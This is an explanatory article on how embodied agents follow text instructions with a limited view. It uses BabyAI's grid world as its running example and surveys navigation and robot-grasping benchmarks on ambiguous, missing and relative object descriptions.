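# How agents follow text instructions when they see only part of their surroundings

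## The task: an instruction, a limited view and a target

Instruction following under partial observability is a problem in artificial intelligence and robotics. A person gives an agent (a robot, or a program that controls a body in a simulated world) a text instruction such as "pick up the ball on your left". The agent must carry it out using a camera or other sensor that shows only part of its surroundings. It must work out which thing the words describe, which researchers call grounding, and find that thing if it is out of view.

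Terry Winograd's SHRDLU moved simulated blocks in response to typed English around 1970, but the program had a record of where every block was. Later robot command systems mostly translated a sentence into a formal plan. In 2017 and 2018, several groups built simulated worlds in which a neural network could learn, over many attempts, what the words refer to and how to act on them.

The running example here is BabyAI, which researchers at the Mila institute in Montreal released in 2018. It is probably the easiest of these worlds to picture.

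### One episode in BabyAI

A BabyAI world is a flat grid. Each cell is empty or holds one thing: a piece of wall, a door, a ball, a box or a key. Walls divide the grid into rooms, doors join the rooms, and a locked door needs a key of the same colour. The agent occupies one cell and faces one of four directions. The Farama Foundation is a non-profit that maintains Minigrid, the software library that now contains BabyAI. Its *Synth Loc* page lists the agent's actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, and toggle (which opens or closes a door). A seventh action, "done", has no use in these levels.

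At each step the agent sees a patch of 7 by 7 cells. It stands in the middle of the patch's near edge, so it sees its own row and six rows ahead, three cells to either side, and nothing behind it. Walls and closed doors block the view. According to the notes to Mila's *BabyAI 1.1*, the agent receives three numbers for each visible cell rather than a picture. They encode the type of thing in the cell, its colour, and whether a door is open, closed or locked. That makes 147 numbers per step.

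The instructions come from a small artificial subset of English called Baby Language. The commands are "go to", "pick up", "open" and "put ... next to ...", and a sentence can chain them, as in "pick up the grey box behind you, then open a door". In *Synth Loc*, a description of a movable object names one of six colours, one of three types and, optionally, one of four locations: in front of you, behind you, on your left or on your right. That gives 90 descriptions. A "put" command takes two of them, so it alone yields 8,100 sentences.

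Take the instruction "put the red ball next to the box on your left", and this room, with walls all round and the agent (^) facing up the page:

```
.  .  .  .  .  .
.  G  .  .  .  P
.  .  .  .  K  .
.  .  .  ^  .  .
.  .  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  R  .  .
```

G is a grey box, P a purple box, K a blue key and R the red ball. The agent's first patch covers the top four rows. It contains two boxes but not the ball, so the agent has to look elsewhere for it.

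| Action | What the agent sees afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| Turn left | The red ball, two cells to its left. The purple box and the key drop out of view. |
| Turn left | The ball, two cells straight ahead. Both boxes are now behind the agent. |
| Forward | The ball, in the next cell. |
| Pick up | An empty stretch of floor. The agent holds the ball. |
| Turn right | The grey box, at the very edge of the patch. |
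| Forward, forward | The grey box, still at the edge. |
| Turn right | The grey box, three cells straight ahead. |
| Forward | The grey box, with one empty cell in between. |
| Drop | The ball, in that cell, touching the box. The episode ends. |

This takes ten actions. The text is the **instruction**, and an **observation** is what the agent's sensors show at one step. The red ball is the **target**, the object the agent has to find, and the grey box is the **reference object**, which determines where the ball must go. A **qualifying object** is any object that fits a description as given. Only the grey box qualifies as "the box on your left", but both boxes qualify as "the box". The purple box and the key are **distractors**, objects in the scene that are not the target. The agent's **policy** is the rule it uses to choose actions based on the observations and the instruction, and is now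 nearly always a neural network.

BabyAI defines "left" by the agent's starting position and direction. By the time the agent picked up the ball, it was facing down the page and the grey box was on its right.

### The automatic checker

Every BabyAI level pairs the grid and the instruction with a verifier, a small program that checks whether the agent has carried out the instruction, as the Farama Foundation's *BabyAI Environments* page explains. In an early version, found in the code of Facebook's *modeling_long_term_future*, the verifier scans the entire grid, including cells the agent has never seen, and lists every object whose type, colour, state and location match the description. After each action, it runs one test that depends on the instruction. For "go to", the agent must be facing a listed object. For "pick up", it must be holding a listed object and have held nothing just before.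 For "open", the door in front of it must be on the list and open. The episode above needs a test added in the current library, which requires the agent to drop a listed object in a cell next to a listed reference object.

Because the test is mechanical, researchers can run millions of episodes without a human judge. Its weakness is that the agent never has to announce that it has found the target, so an agent that ignored the text and walked up to every object in turn would eventually pass most "go to" tests.

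An agent can still succeed this way, but it earns a lower reward. A success earns 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed), and a failure earns 0. With a limit of 100 steps, the ten-action episode earns 0.91, while a success at step 80 earns 0.28. The **success rate**, the share of episodes in which the agent completes the task by the benchmark's own criterion, counts both successes equally, but other scores penalize detours.

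### The task in symbols

Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Minigrid & Miniworld*, define these environments as partially observable Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete information. Such a process is a tuple (X, A, O, T, R, Ω, γ):

- X is the set of states. A state is the complete situation: every cell of the grid, the agent's position and heading, and whatever it is holding.
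- A is the set of actions.
- T : X × A → X is the transition function, which gives the next state. By default it involves no chance.
- O is the set of possible observations, and Ω : X → O is the observation function. In BabyAI, Ω cuts the visible patch out of the full grid.
- R : X × A → ℝ is the reward function. By default it is zero until the agent completes the task.
- γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, is the discount factor. A reward t steps away counts γᵗ times its face value.

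Partial observability enters through Ω, since many different states give the same observation. Go back to the moment after the agent picked up the ball. It saw bare floor. Had the grey box stood one row higher, it would have seen exactly the same bare floor, yet it would have needed one more step forward later on. The latest observation often cannot settle what to do, so the policy needs the history

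h_t = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, a_{t−1}, o_t),

that is, everything the agent has observed and done so far. Writing ℓ for the instruction, the policy is π(a_t | h_t, ℓ), the probability of each action given the history and the text.

Some papers leave the history of what the agent has seen out of the formal definition of its policy. In *Gated-Attention Architectures for Task-Oriented Language Grounding*, Chaplot, Rajagopal and colleagues (2017) trained agents to walk to a described object in a three-dimensional world built on the video game Doom. They define the policy as a function of the current image and the instruction alone. But the network they trained by trial and error has a memory layer, which they added because the agent might need to remember objects it had seen earlier, so in practice its actions can also depend on earlier images.

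What does the instruction do in this scheme? Suppose the agent in the room above gets "put the red ball next to the box on your right". The walls, the objects, the view and the effect of every action stay as they were. The only thing that changes is which outcome earns a reward, and the ten actions in the table now earn nothing. An instruction therefore selects one reward function R_ℓ from a family of them, and the agent's aim is to maximise

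E [ Σ_t γᵗ R_ℓ(x_t, a_t) ],

the expected discounted reward, averaged over the rooms and instructions it may meet.

One can turn this back into a single ordinary decision process by making the instruction part of the state. The state becomes the pair (x, ℓ). An action changes x and leaves ℓ alone, so the next state is (T(x, a), ℓ). The observation becomes (Ω(x), ℓ): a partial view of the room with the full text attached. The reward for action a in state (x, ℓ) is R_ℓ(x, a). Minigrid works in just this way. Each observation has a field called "mission" that holds the text, and the text can change when a new episode begins. (Strictly, x must also record the agent's starting pose and the number of steps taken, since "left" depends on the one and the reward on the other.)

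An instruction in this sense does not have to be language. In Minigrid's simplest instructed level, instructions have the form "go to the red ball", with six possible colours and three object types. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues point out that such instructions can be encoded as a one-hot vector, which amounts to numbering them from 1 to 18. One could number the 8,100 "put" sentences too, but this would hide the words they share, so what an agent learned about red balls from one sentence would not help it with another.

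The formalism also allows a policy to ignore ℓ. If each training room suited only one instruction, the agent could earn full reward by looking at the room and never using the text.

The task definition also applies without a grid. In Miniworld, Minigrid's three-dimensional counterpart, the agent sees a colour image of 80 by 60 pixels from its own viewpoint, and the rest of the definition stays the same.

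### Search, route following and single images

Researchers study several tasks that combine language with vision, and it is easy to take a good result on one as evidence about another.

In referring expression comprehension, a system gets one image and a phrase, and marks the object the phrase describes. Given a picture of the whole room above, it would have to mark the grey box. This can be hard when several objects look alike, but every candidate is already in the picture, so the system does not have to explore, remember anything or choose actions. *REVERIE* (2019), a benchmark set in real buildings, builds on this task but does not provide a single image with every candidate in it. The agent cannot see the target from where it starts, and the candidates come from panoramas taken at every viewpoint it could visit.

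In route following, the agent still moves and has a limited view, but the instruction describes the way, telling it for example to turn around, take one step and pick up what is in front of it. The best-known benchmark, R2R, pairs written routes with paths through real interiors. *EMS-Nav* (2026) describes R2R and its successors as mainly testing whether an agent can follow a route given in words. The agent must still recognise landmarks and keep track of how far along the route it has got, but it doesn't have to decide where to look, because whoever wrote the route already knew where it led.

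The dataset in *GN0* (2026) can turn the same path into two missions. One specifies the destination with a goal image and a short text, and leaves the agent to find the route. The other describes the route in words. Since the building and the path are identical, a gap in performance between the two has to come from how the mission is specified.

An agent that must search for a described object faces all of these difficulties together, as in BabyAI's larger levels. *GG-Nav* (2026) distinguishes object-goal navigation, where any member of a category will do ("find a chair"), from instance-goal navigation, where the user means one particular chair. Object-goal navigation is easier because the agent can stop at the first chair it meets. In an interactive variant, the user's request may be too vague to single out an object, and the agent can ask for clarification.

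| Task | Link words to things | Tell similar objects apart | Act on a partial view | Decide where to look |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pick out an object in one image | yes | yes | no | no |
| Follow a described route | yes | sometimes, for landmarks | yes | hardly |
| Find any object of a category | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Find one described object | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A model that marks objects in photographs almost perfectly has therefore shown nothing about whether it would turn round to look for the ball.

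### Two ways to learn a policy

In imitation learning, a teacher supplies the right actions, and training adjusts the policy until it chooses the same ones. The teacher can be a person or a hand-written program.

In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and receives rewards, without anyone showing it what to do. Training then makes the actions that led to higher reward more likely.

Chaplot and colleagues used both imitation learning and reinforcement learning in their Doom world. For imitation, their teacher was a program that read the target's location from the game engine and turned towards it at once, even when the target was out of the agent's view. An agent that copies such a teacher therefore gets no examples of how to search. For reinforcement learning, they gave a positive reward for reaching the target and a negative one for reaching any other object, and the episode ended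 at the first object reached. Each episode had five objects, so an agent that walked to one at random would be right about a fifth of the time, which is the baseline for their success rates.

In BabyAI, mistakes have milder consequences, but the agent also gets less feedback. Facing the wrong box only delays the agent, but it gets no reward until it finishes the task, and an untrained agent acting at random will rarely carry the right ball to the right box.

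Demonstrations are one way round this, and they are plentiful. In *Minari*, Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026) published 170 BabyAI datasets of 1,000 episodes each, recorded from a hand-written program called the BabyAI bot. They describe the bot as solving every level, but according to the Farama Foundation's *Put Next* page, it cannot solve some bonus configurations of the "put next to" task. Each level comes in two versions, one with the usual partial view and one with the full grid, so a researcher can train the same policy on both and measure how much the limited view lowers performance.

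## When no object, one object or several objects fit the description

In the BabyAI room above, "the box" fits two boxes, "the box on your left" fits one, and "the green box" fits none. How hard an instruction is to follow depends a good deal on that number. Let d be the description in the instruction and x the state of the world. The set of qualifying objects is

Q(d, x) = { o in x : o fits d },

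and k is its size. Q covers the whole building, including rooms the agent has never entered. An agent that has seen one red door therefore doesn't know whether k is 1 or 5, and an agent that has seen no red door doesn't know whether k is 0.

### "A red door" and "the red door"

"Open a red door" leaves the choice to the agent. Every red door counts, so a building with many of them makes the task easier. "Open the red door" presupposes that exactly one door fits. If that is true, the agent can stop searching at the first red door it meets. If no door is red, nothing the agent does will carry out the instruction. If several are red, the speaker presumably means one of them and has not said enough to single it out. (Everyday English is looser than this. People say "the door" in a house full of doors and mean the one nearby.)

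Benchmarks mostly ignore whether an instruction says "a" or "the". The BabyAI checker accepts any object on its list in either case. *LangMap* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the template "Find the ..." even for goals where any object of the category counts. *Collaborative Instance Object Navigation* (Taioli, Zorzi and colleagues, 2024) opens its episodes with the same words but counts only one particular object, on average one of about six. An agent told to "Find the cabinet" therefore cannot tell from the words whether any cabinet will count or only a particular one.

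### How each word shrinks the set

Suppose a flat has six chairs: two white ones at the kitchen table, a white one beside the bed, a black one at the desk and two green ones in the living room. The speaker wants the chair beside the bed.

| Description | k | Chance that a random pick among the matches is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| chair | 6 | 17% |
| white chair | 3 | 33% |
| white chair beside the bed | 1 | 100% |
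| black chair beside the bed | 0 | no match to pick |

The last column is 1/k, the probability that the agent picks the right object when the speaker means a specific one and the agent chooses among the k matches with equal probability. If the instruction said "a white chair", any match would be right.

Adding a word to a description either shrinks the set of matching objects or leaves it unchanged. In this flat, "chair beside the bed" already matches only one object, so "white" is redundant, though it still helps an agent that can see the chair but not the bed. Each added word also gives the speaker another chance to make a mistake, as in the last row.

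### Several objects fit

LangMap is a set of more than 18,000 search tasks in three-dimensional scans of 36 real buildings. Its goals have four levels of specificity, which affect how many objects count. At the scene level, any object of the category counts ("armchair"). At the room level, it must be in a given type of room ("armchair in the bedroom"), and at the region level, in one particular room ("armchair in the bedroom with a geometric rug"). At the instance level, only one object counts ("armchair beside the bed and balcony"). The agent has 500 steps per goal and succeeds if it stops within one metre of any object that counts.

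Writing a description that fits only one object is hard because the writer has to know what else is in the building. LangMap's seven annotators worked from a screen that showed the target next to the other objects of its kind in the same building. They grouped related categories, such as coffee tables and tables, so they could compare objects across them. For each target they wrote a concise description, averaging about five words, and a detailed one, averaging about sixteen. They described rooms in the same way, from panoramas. A second annotator checked each description. Although the first annotator could see the similar objects, about 23% of first drafts needed revision, mainly because they did not distinguish the target well enough and less often because they were false. The work took about 630 person-hours. Ten independent auditors later tried to match descriptions to objects, each shown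 among five to ten similar ones, and 92.5% of their 200 judgments gave a unique and correct match.

GOAT-Bench, an earlier and widely used set of navigation tasks, relied on a **vision-language model** (VLM), a model trained on images and text that answers in text, to describe each object from pictures of it. Miao and colleagues inspected ten scenes, about 30% of the evaluation set, and found that 39.8% of the object descriptions were faulty (9.9% contained errors and 29.9% were ambiguous). One ambiguous description, of a white kitchen cabinet with a marble countertop near the oven and stove, also fits two other cabinets in the same kitchen.

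Miao and colleagues also had two VLMs match descriptions to pictures for the objects that both benchmarks cover. GPT-4o matched 81.3% of LangMap's descriptions correctly and 58.4% of GOAT-Bench's, which are four times as long. The gap was almost the same with the second VLM. These results support their audit, which one might otherwise discount a little because they were presenting a rival benchmark.

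Faults like these limit any agent's score. When a description fits k objects, even an agent that understood every word would have only a 1/k chance of choosing the right one. If each ambiguous description fits two objects and the erroneous descriptions never lead to the right object, a perfect agent would score 60.2% + 29.9%/2, or about 75%, on the scenes that Miao and colleagues inspected.

Agents still fail most of the time, even with LangMap's cleaner descriptions. The table gives success rates for single goals with concise descriptions. Uni-NaVid and PlaNaVid-7B, the LangMap team's own agent, each use one colour camera, while MTU3D has panoramic images with depth.

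| Level | PlaNaVid-7B | Uni-NaVid | MTU3D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scene | 35.8% | 33.8% | 31.4% |
| Room | 34.7% | 33.2% | 32.5% |
| Region | 31.1% | 30.1% | 33.6% |
| Instance | 27.8% | 26.2% | 23.8% |

Each agent scores about eight points lower when it must find one particular armchair instead of any armchair. Distance does not explain the drop, since the distances to the nearest valid target are similar at all four levels. In a building with two armchairs, an agent that attended only to the category would lose about half its successes, more than these agents lost. So the agents probably make some use of the extra words, unless many of the instance-level targets were the only objects of their kind. The detailed descriptions added another two to five points at the instance level.

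Where do the failures come from? Miao and colleagues sorted those of PlaNaVid-7B in longer episodes with five goals in a row.

| Level | Came within 1 m of a target | Failures: never found it | Failures: found it but did not stop properly | Failures: stopped at the wrong room, region or object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scene | 69.9% | 24.3% | 75.7% | not applicable |
| Room | 67.2% | 22.1% | 65.8% | 12.1% |
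| Region | 61.7% | 28.1% | 61.1% | 10.8% |
| Instance | 36.7% | 48.9% | 31.4% | 19.7% |

When any armchair will do, the agent usually gets close to one but fails to stop there. When only one particular armchair will do, failing to find it accounts for 48.9% of instance-level failures, and stopping at something else accounts for 19.7%. These figures come from one agent, and each failure gets a single label, even though an agent that stops at the wrong chair may never have seen the right one either. Still, telling similar objects apart seems to be a smaller problem than finding the right one. Better understanding of the words might help with both, because the agent can use a phrase like "beside the bed" to decide where to look as well as to recognize the right chair.

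### Which words agents can use

*LangNavBench* (Raychaudhuri, Cancelli and colleagues, 2025) breaks success down by the kind of word in the description. It uses synthetic homes, where the true colour and material of every object are recorded. GPT-4 turned these records into sentences, which people then checked. Each episode has three goals in succession, and when the description is coarse, such as "candle", any candle counts.

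The best two agents, MLFM and OneMap-v2, both build a map of image features and look for the place that best matches the text. MLFM, the team's own agent, keeps three layers for different heights, while OneMap-v2 keeps one flat layer.

| Cue in the description | Example | MLFM | OneMap-v2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | candle | 37.9% | 29.1% |
| Colour | brown chair | 38.5% | 26.9% |
| Size | small candle | 41.7% | 41.7% |
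| Material | wooden shoe rack | 64.4% | 0.0% |
| Support | potted plant on the console table | 27.3% | 22.1% |
| Other modifier | easy chair | 27.9% | 21.1% |
| Number | cabinet with two doors | 14.3% | 7.1% |
| State | illuminated makeup mirror | 14.3% | 57.1% |
| Texture | knitted bath mat | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These scores don't reliably rank the words by difficulty. All the scores for number and state are multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that they rest on very few goals. The 43-point gap on state could be a difference of only six goals. The material score depends heavily on the image features. When the team replaced MLFM's image features with those of another model, BLIP-2, the material score fell from 64.4% to 16.3%, while the texture score rose from 0% to 20%.

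In the first two rows, MLFM did no better when any object of the category counted than when the description included a colour. A larger Q should make the task easier, so something other than choosing between candidates must be limiting the agent's performance. In 48.3% of its failures, MLFM ran out of steps while still exploring, close to the LangMap figure for goals never found. But it also made more mistakes about what it saw. Wrong detections caused 31.7% of failures, and wrong places on the map caused another 17.0%.

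### One object fits, among distractors

A robot arm at a table has much less searching to do. If it picks up the wrong thing, the likely causes are the words, the vision or the grasp.

*Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (Vo, Hanyu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with **vision-language-action models** (VLAs), which output robot actions and are mostly built on VLMs. The researchers further trained each of four leading VLAs (Pi-0, Pi-0 FAST, Pi-0.5 and GR00T N1.5) on 2,000 demonstrations of putting a grocery item into a bin, all with one item on the table. In the tests, the instruction named one item, and the table also held 0, 1, 4 or 7 distractors, with 100 trials per setting.

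With no distractors, every model succeeded at least 80% of the time. As distractors were added, the four VLAs' success rates fell below 10%. Pi-0 succeeded 5% of the time with four distractors. An arm that ignored the text, picked one of the five items at random and handled it well would have succeeded 20% of the time, so ignoring the name cannot fully explain Pi-0's failures. The clutter must also have disrupted its aim or its grasp.

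The team's remedy, OBEYED-VLA, removes the distractors from the model's view. A VLM marks the objects in the camera images that the instruction mentions. The system blanks out everything else, converts what remains into a depth image and passes that to the VLA. With Pi-0 as the VLA, the system succeeded 85% of the time with four distractors and about 80% with seven. A simpler version, which blanks out the rest of the image but doesn't use depth images, raised Pi-0's success rate from 5% to 71%.

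The comparison is slightly unfair to the plain VLAs. In their further training, the table never held more than one item, so grasping whatever was there always worked and the item's name added no information. The test shows that their earlier training did not prevent them from learning to ignore the name, but it leaves open whether a VLA trained on cluttered tables would fail in the same way.

### Nothing fits

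Vo and colleagues also put a single item on the table and told the robot to pick up a different one, for example mustard when only ketchup was there. The robot should then leave the item alone. Pi-0, Pi-0 FAST and Pi-0.5 usually grasped it anyway, often in more than 75% of trials for a given pair of items. In a larger test with all the models, Pi-0.5 left the item alone at most 40% of the time, and the other plain VLAs did so 10 to 15% of the time. OBEYED-VLA did so about 95% of the time, presumably because the VLM found nothing on the table to mark as the named item.

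On a table, one look is enough to establish that the mustard is missing. In a building, the agent has to search first, and it is never obvious when it has searched enough. Suppose the object is in the room with probability 1/2, and the agent has seen a share c of the places where it could be, without missing anything there. The probability that the object is in the room after all is

(1 − c) / (2 − c).

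At c = 0.7 this is still 23%.

In *VLN-NF*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that includes instructions to find an object that is not in the room. People do give such instructions. The paper cites a psychological study in which participants misremembered where an item was about once in seven tries. The researchers started with instructions from *REVERIE*, which name an object in a room of a real building. A language model replaced the object with a plausible one that is not in that room, and an object detector searched every panorama of the room to confirm this. Each false instruction is paired with a true one that has the same starting point and room, so an agent that always gives the same answer is right half the time. A manual check of 5% of the pairs found errors in fewer than 2% of those checked.

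The agent must reach the room, look around, and either stop at the object or answer "not found". The main score, REV-SPL, is zero unless the agent reaches the room and decides correctly. Otherwise it equals

C × min(p, ℓ) / max(p, ℓ),

where C is the share of the room's objects that the agent saw, p is the length of its path inside the room and ℓ is the length of a reference search. Both giving up early and wandering lower the score. The third column below divides the second by the first.

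| Agent | Reached the room | Reached it and decided correctly | Correct decisions among those that reached it | REV-SPL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DUET | 53.8% | 33.8% | 63% | 4.2% |
| NavGPT | 8.2% | 5.4% | 66% | 1.0% |
| MapGPT | 30.0% | 14.0% | 47% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39.4% | 22.0% | 56% | 1.5% |
| ROAM with GPT-3.5 | 58.6% | 37.6% | 64% | 6.1% |
| ROAM with GPT-4o | 62.6% | 41.4% | 66% | 5.6% |

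ROAM, the team's own agent, uses a trained network to get to the room and a language model to search it. Su and colleagues stress that it beats DUET by 45% on REV-SPL. But the third column shows that no agent, once in the right room, was right more than about two thirds of the time, when a coin toss would be right half the time. The language models here are old by late 2026, and current ones may well do better.

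"Not found" answers were also often premature. Su and colleagues examined the cases where ROAM with GPT-3.5 gave this answer although the object was there. In 55.7% of them, it had never reached the right room. Errors in recognising objects caused another 31.0%, and poor searching inside the room caused the remaining 13.3%.

### Asking the user

When several objects fit, the agent can ask which one the user means. *Interactive Visual Grounding of Referring Expressions for Human-Robot Interaction* (Shridhar and Hsu, 2018) describes a robot arm that did this for objects on a table. The robot narrowed the candidates by their own attributes, then by their relations to each other. If more than one remained, it pointed at a candidate and asked "Do you mean ...?" followed by a description. The user could say yes, say no or correct the robot. Asking about specific objects made the task 1.6 times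 faster on average.

That robot had all the candidates in front of it. Taioli and colleagues moved the problem into unknown buildings and named the task Collaborative Instance Object Navigation, or CoIN. The user gives only a category ("Find the picture"), and the agent may ask open questions on the way. Their agent, AIUTA, adds a questioning module to an existing exploration method called VLFM. It works like this whenever VLFM detects an object of the right category:

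1. A VLM describes the object, and a language model puts further questions to the VLM to fill in missing details.
2. The language model turns each detail into a check such as "Is the wall light blue?" The VLM must answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know".
3. AIUTA measures how uncertain the VLM is by the entropy of its three answer probabilities, divided by the maximum, log 3. Above 0.75 it treats the detail as uncertain and drops it. Probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.58, so the detail stays. With 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 the value is 0.82, and the detail goes.
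4. The language model scores how well the remaining description agrees with what the user has said so far. At 7 or more the agent stops, taking the object to be the target. Below 5 it moves on without bothering the user. In between, it asks a question and adds the answer to its facts.

The test set, CoIN-Bench, has 1,649 episodes. A VLM with a picture of the target plays the user. When 20 people played the user in 40 easier episodes, the success rate was 42.5%, the same as with the simulated user.

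On the full benchmark, AIUTA succeeded in 7.4% of episodes with familiar categories, 14.4% with synonyms for them and 6.7% with new categories. It asked fewer than two questions per successful episode. VLFM without questions succeeded in 0.4%, 0% and 0%. Questions clearly help, but success rates are still very low. With about five distractors per episode, an agent that found every candidate and then chose blindly would be right about one time in six, more often than AIUTA was in any of the three groups. Many of AIUTA's failures must therefore come from not finding the candidates or not stopping within 25 centimetres of the right one, and the user's answers cannot help with either problem.

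### A full description or a question?

One could object that the user should say more at the start. Jang and Kim (2026), in *Context-Nav*, argue that a detailed description already contains the context needed to identify the target, and that in many settings no one is available to answer questions. Their agent uses the whole description to decide where to search, without asking questions, and outperformed AIUTA on CoIN-Bench. However, it started with more information than AIUTA, which received only the target's category.

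Zorzi, Taioli and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Interaction, Beyond Policy*, provide evidence on both sides. They removed navigation from the task and showed the agent a series of pictures, first distractors and then the target. The agent could accept or reject each picture, or ask a question. The initial description ranged from a bare category to one with colour, context and a distinctive feature. Light-CoNav, a small model they had trained for the task, made 6% of its decisions correctly with only the category and 68% with the fullest description, which supports the objection.

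When the description gave only the object's category, Light-CoNav tended to decide at once when it should have asked a question. Gemini 3 Flash, a much larger model, asked roughly one question per picture and made 93% of its decisions correctly, averaged over all kinds of description. So the poor result with short descriptions is due more to small models not asking than to any limit on what asking can achieve.

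AIUTA also kept asking questions when it had detailed descriptions. In the navigation test, it asked 1.3 to 1.5 questions, and its success rose by only 0.5 to 3 points. Zorzi and colleagues attribute this gain to the better quality of their descriptions. However, the older scores they compare with are identical to those from Taioli and colleagues' original run, in which AIUTA was given only the object's category. The gain may come from having a description at all, or from the stronger model that now played the user.

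Taioli and colleagues answer the objection by arguing that users may be unable or unwilling to give every detail in advance. LangMap's annotation record strengthens this reply. Whether a description is "full" depends on the distractors, and LangMap's annotators had to revise nearly a quarter of their first drafts even though they could see the distractors on screen. Someone calling from the next room, who can't see them, will do worse. Once the agent has explored, it can judge better than the user which detail matters.

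In *ProCompNav*, Kwon, Lee and colleagues (2026) built an agent around this idea. It first collects candidates, normally five, without asking any questions. It then takes the two most similar candidates, looks for an attribute that they share and the others lack, and asks whether the target has it. The attribute doesn't have to be unique to the target, because it only needs to split the group. The agent removes every candidate that doesn't match the answer and repeats the process until one is left. If the answers rule out all of them, it goes back to exploring.

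Picking out one of five equally likely candidates with yes/no questions takes at least 2.4 questions on average. ProCompNav averaged 2.2 to 2.3, though it sometimes had fewer than five candidates to separate. The table uses CoIN-Bench's familiar categories to compare ProCompNav with AIUTA's approach of judging each candidate on its own. Kwon and colleagues count a stop within one metre as a success, so the table's success rates are not comparable with the earlier ones.

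| Strategy | Success rate | Questions | Length of the user's answers, in tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge each candidate as it appears | 10.5% | 1.2 | 109.5 |
| Collect candidates, then judge each one | 17.5% | 4.1 | 460.2 |
| Collect candidates, then split them with yes/no questions | 23.7% | 2.2 | 4.2 |

About half of the improvement comes from waiting to collect candidates, and the rest comes from comparing them. The agent also takes a longer route through the building. If ProCompNav has not found five candidates by step 400 of 500, it starts asking about the ones it has found, which may not include the target.

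## Relative location: left of what, and seen from where

"The chair to the left of the bed" can refer to different chairs depending on where the speaker is, whereas "the chair beside the bed" refers to the same chair from anywhere. If there is a chair on each side, someone facing the bed from its foot and someone sitting up in it will mean different chairs, because their left hands are on opposite sides. Speakers seldom state their **frame of reference**, the viewpoint or set of axes that fixes what words such as "left" and "behind" mean.

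### Three frames of reference

Linguists usually distinguish absolute, intrinsic and relative frames of reference. *Allocentric Perceiver* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an example that separates them, in which a man faces the camera and a bag is on the left side of the picture. Suppose the camera is at (0, 0) and points north, the man is at (0, 3) and the bag is at (−1, 3), with x running east and y running north in metres.

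| Frame | What fixes the directions | Where the bag is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute | The compass, or some other fixed feature of the surroundings | West of the man |
| Intrinsic | The reference object's own front and sides | To the man's right, since he faces south |
| Relative | The front and sides of a viewer | To the left of the man, as the camera sees him |

So "the bag to the left of the man" is true in the relative frame and false in the intrinsic one. It has no meaning in the absolute frame, which would need a word like "west". If the man turns his back to the camera, the bag is on his left too, and the two readings agree. If the photographer walks round behind him instead, the readings also agree, but both put the bag on the right.

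The intrinsic frame only works for things that have a front, such as a man, a sofa or a car. Locations around a ball or a round table have to be described using the viewer's axes or the compass. English speakers using the relative frame treat a tree as if it were facing them, so a ball "in front of" the tree lies between the tree and the speaker. Brown University's *Understanding Spatial Language to Find Objects Faster* calls "behind" inherently ambiguous and gives the example of a tourist who hears that an ice cream truck is behind the ticket booth. The truck could be on the far side of the booth from the speaker, or at the back of the booth, away from its counter. Brown's search system, SLOOP, predicts which frame the speaker meant.

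Frames of reference also differ in whether the axes belong to the agent that has to act. Researchers call a self-centred viewpoint egocentric and an other-centred one allocentric. Wang and colleagues imagine a waiter who hears "the red wine on your right" from a guest and "the beer on my right" from a bartender. Both phrases use the intrinsic frame, but the guest's is self-centred for the waiter because it refers to his own right, while the bartender's is other-centred and requires him to work out which side is her right. The relative frame can also be self-centred or other-centred, since "left of the man" can mean left in the agent's own camera image or left as the speaker sees it from across the room.

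Papers on VLMs tend to merge the two distinctions, using "egocentric" for the camera's view and "allocentric" for the reference object's own axes.

### BabyAI's rule as a calculation

BabyAI avoids most of this ambiguity because its location phrases all refer to "you", never to another object as in "left of the box". The agent is therefore always the reference object, and the frame is always intrinsic and self-centred.

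The early checker in the code that Facebook published shows how the rule works. Let s be the agent's starting cell and d₁ = (a, b) its heading, a step of one cell. In this code x grows to the right and y grows *down* the page. The checker then computes

d₂ = (−b, a),

which points to the agent's right, and for an object at p it takes the offset v = p − s. The object is

- in front of you if v · d₁ > 0, and behind you if v · d₁ < 0
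- on your right if v · d₂ > 0, and on your left if v · d₂ < 0.

In the room with the grey and purple boxes from the first section, the agent starts in column 3, row 3 (counting from 0 at the top left) and faces up the page, so d₁ = (0, −1) and d₂ = (1, 0).

| Object | v | v · d₁ | v · d₂ | Phrases that fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grey box | (−2, −2) | 2 | −2 | in front of you, on your left |
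| Purple box | (2, −2) | 2 | 2 | in front of you, on your right |
| Blue key | (1, −1) | 1 | 1 | in front of you, on your right |
| Red ball | (0, 2) | −2 | 0 | behind you |

Each phrase covers half of the grid, apart from the dividing line, and most objects fit two phrases. The phrases are used more loosely than in ordinary English. For example, a box one row ahead and ten columns to the left counts as "in front of you".

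The early version scans the whole grid, so a box three rooms away counts as "on your left" if it lies in the correct half. Later official versions probably restrict the location phrases to the room where the agent starts. That would considerably narrow the search for an agent with a limited view, because it would know that the object is in that room and not behind one of the doors.

### What happens when the agent turns round

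The checker finds the matching objects when an instruction begins and keeps that list, so turning round doesn't change which ball is "on your left". This is sensible, because otherwise an agent could make almost any ball qualify by turning until it was on the left.

It does mean that the agent has to remember how it was facing. Here is a room with two red balls, A and B, and the instruction "pick up the ball on your left":

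```
.  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .
A  .  ^  .  B
.  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .
```

The agent sees ball A two cells to its left and another ball two cells to its right. It should turn left, towards A. If it first turns round, perhaps to look for other balls, every cell in its 7 by 7 patch is the same as before, but A is now on its right, so it should turn right. The correct action differs between the two situations even though the observation and the text are identical.

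While the agent stays on its starting cell, it would only have to store the number of quarter turns it has made. The "left" ball is behind it after one turn to the right, on its right after two, and straight ahead after three. Once the agent has moved, it also needs its displacement, because the line between left and right still runs through the starting cell. If the agent walks past A and looks back, A is in front of it but is still the ball "on your left".

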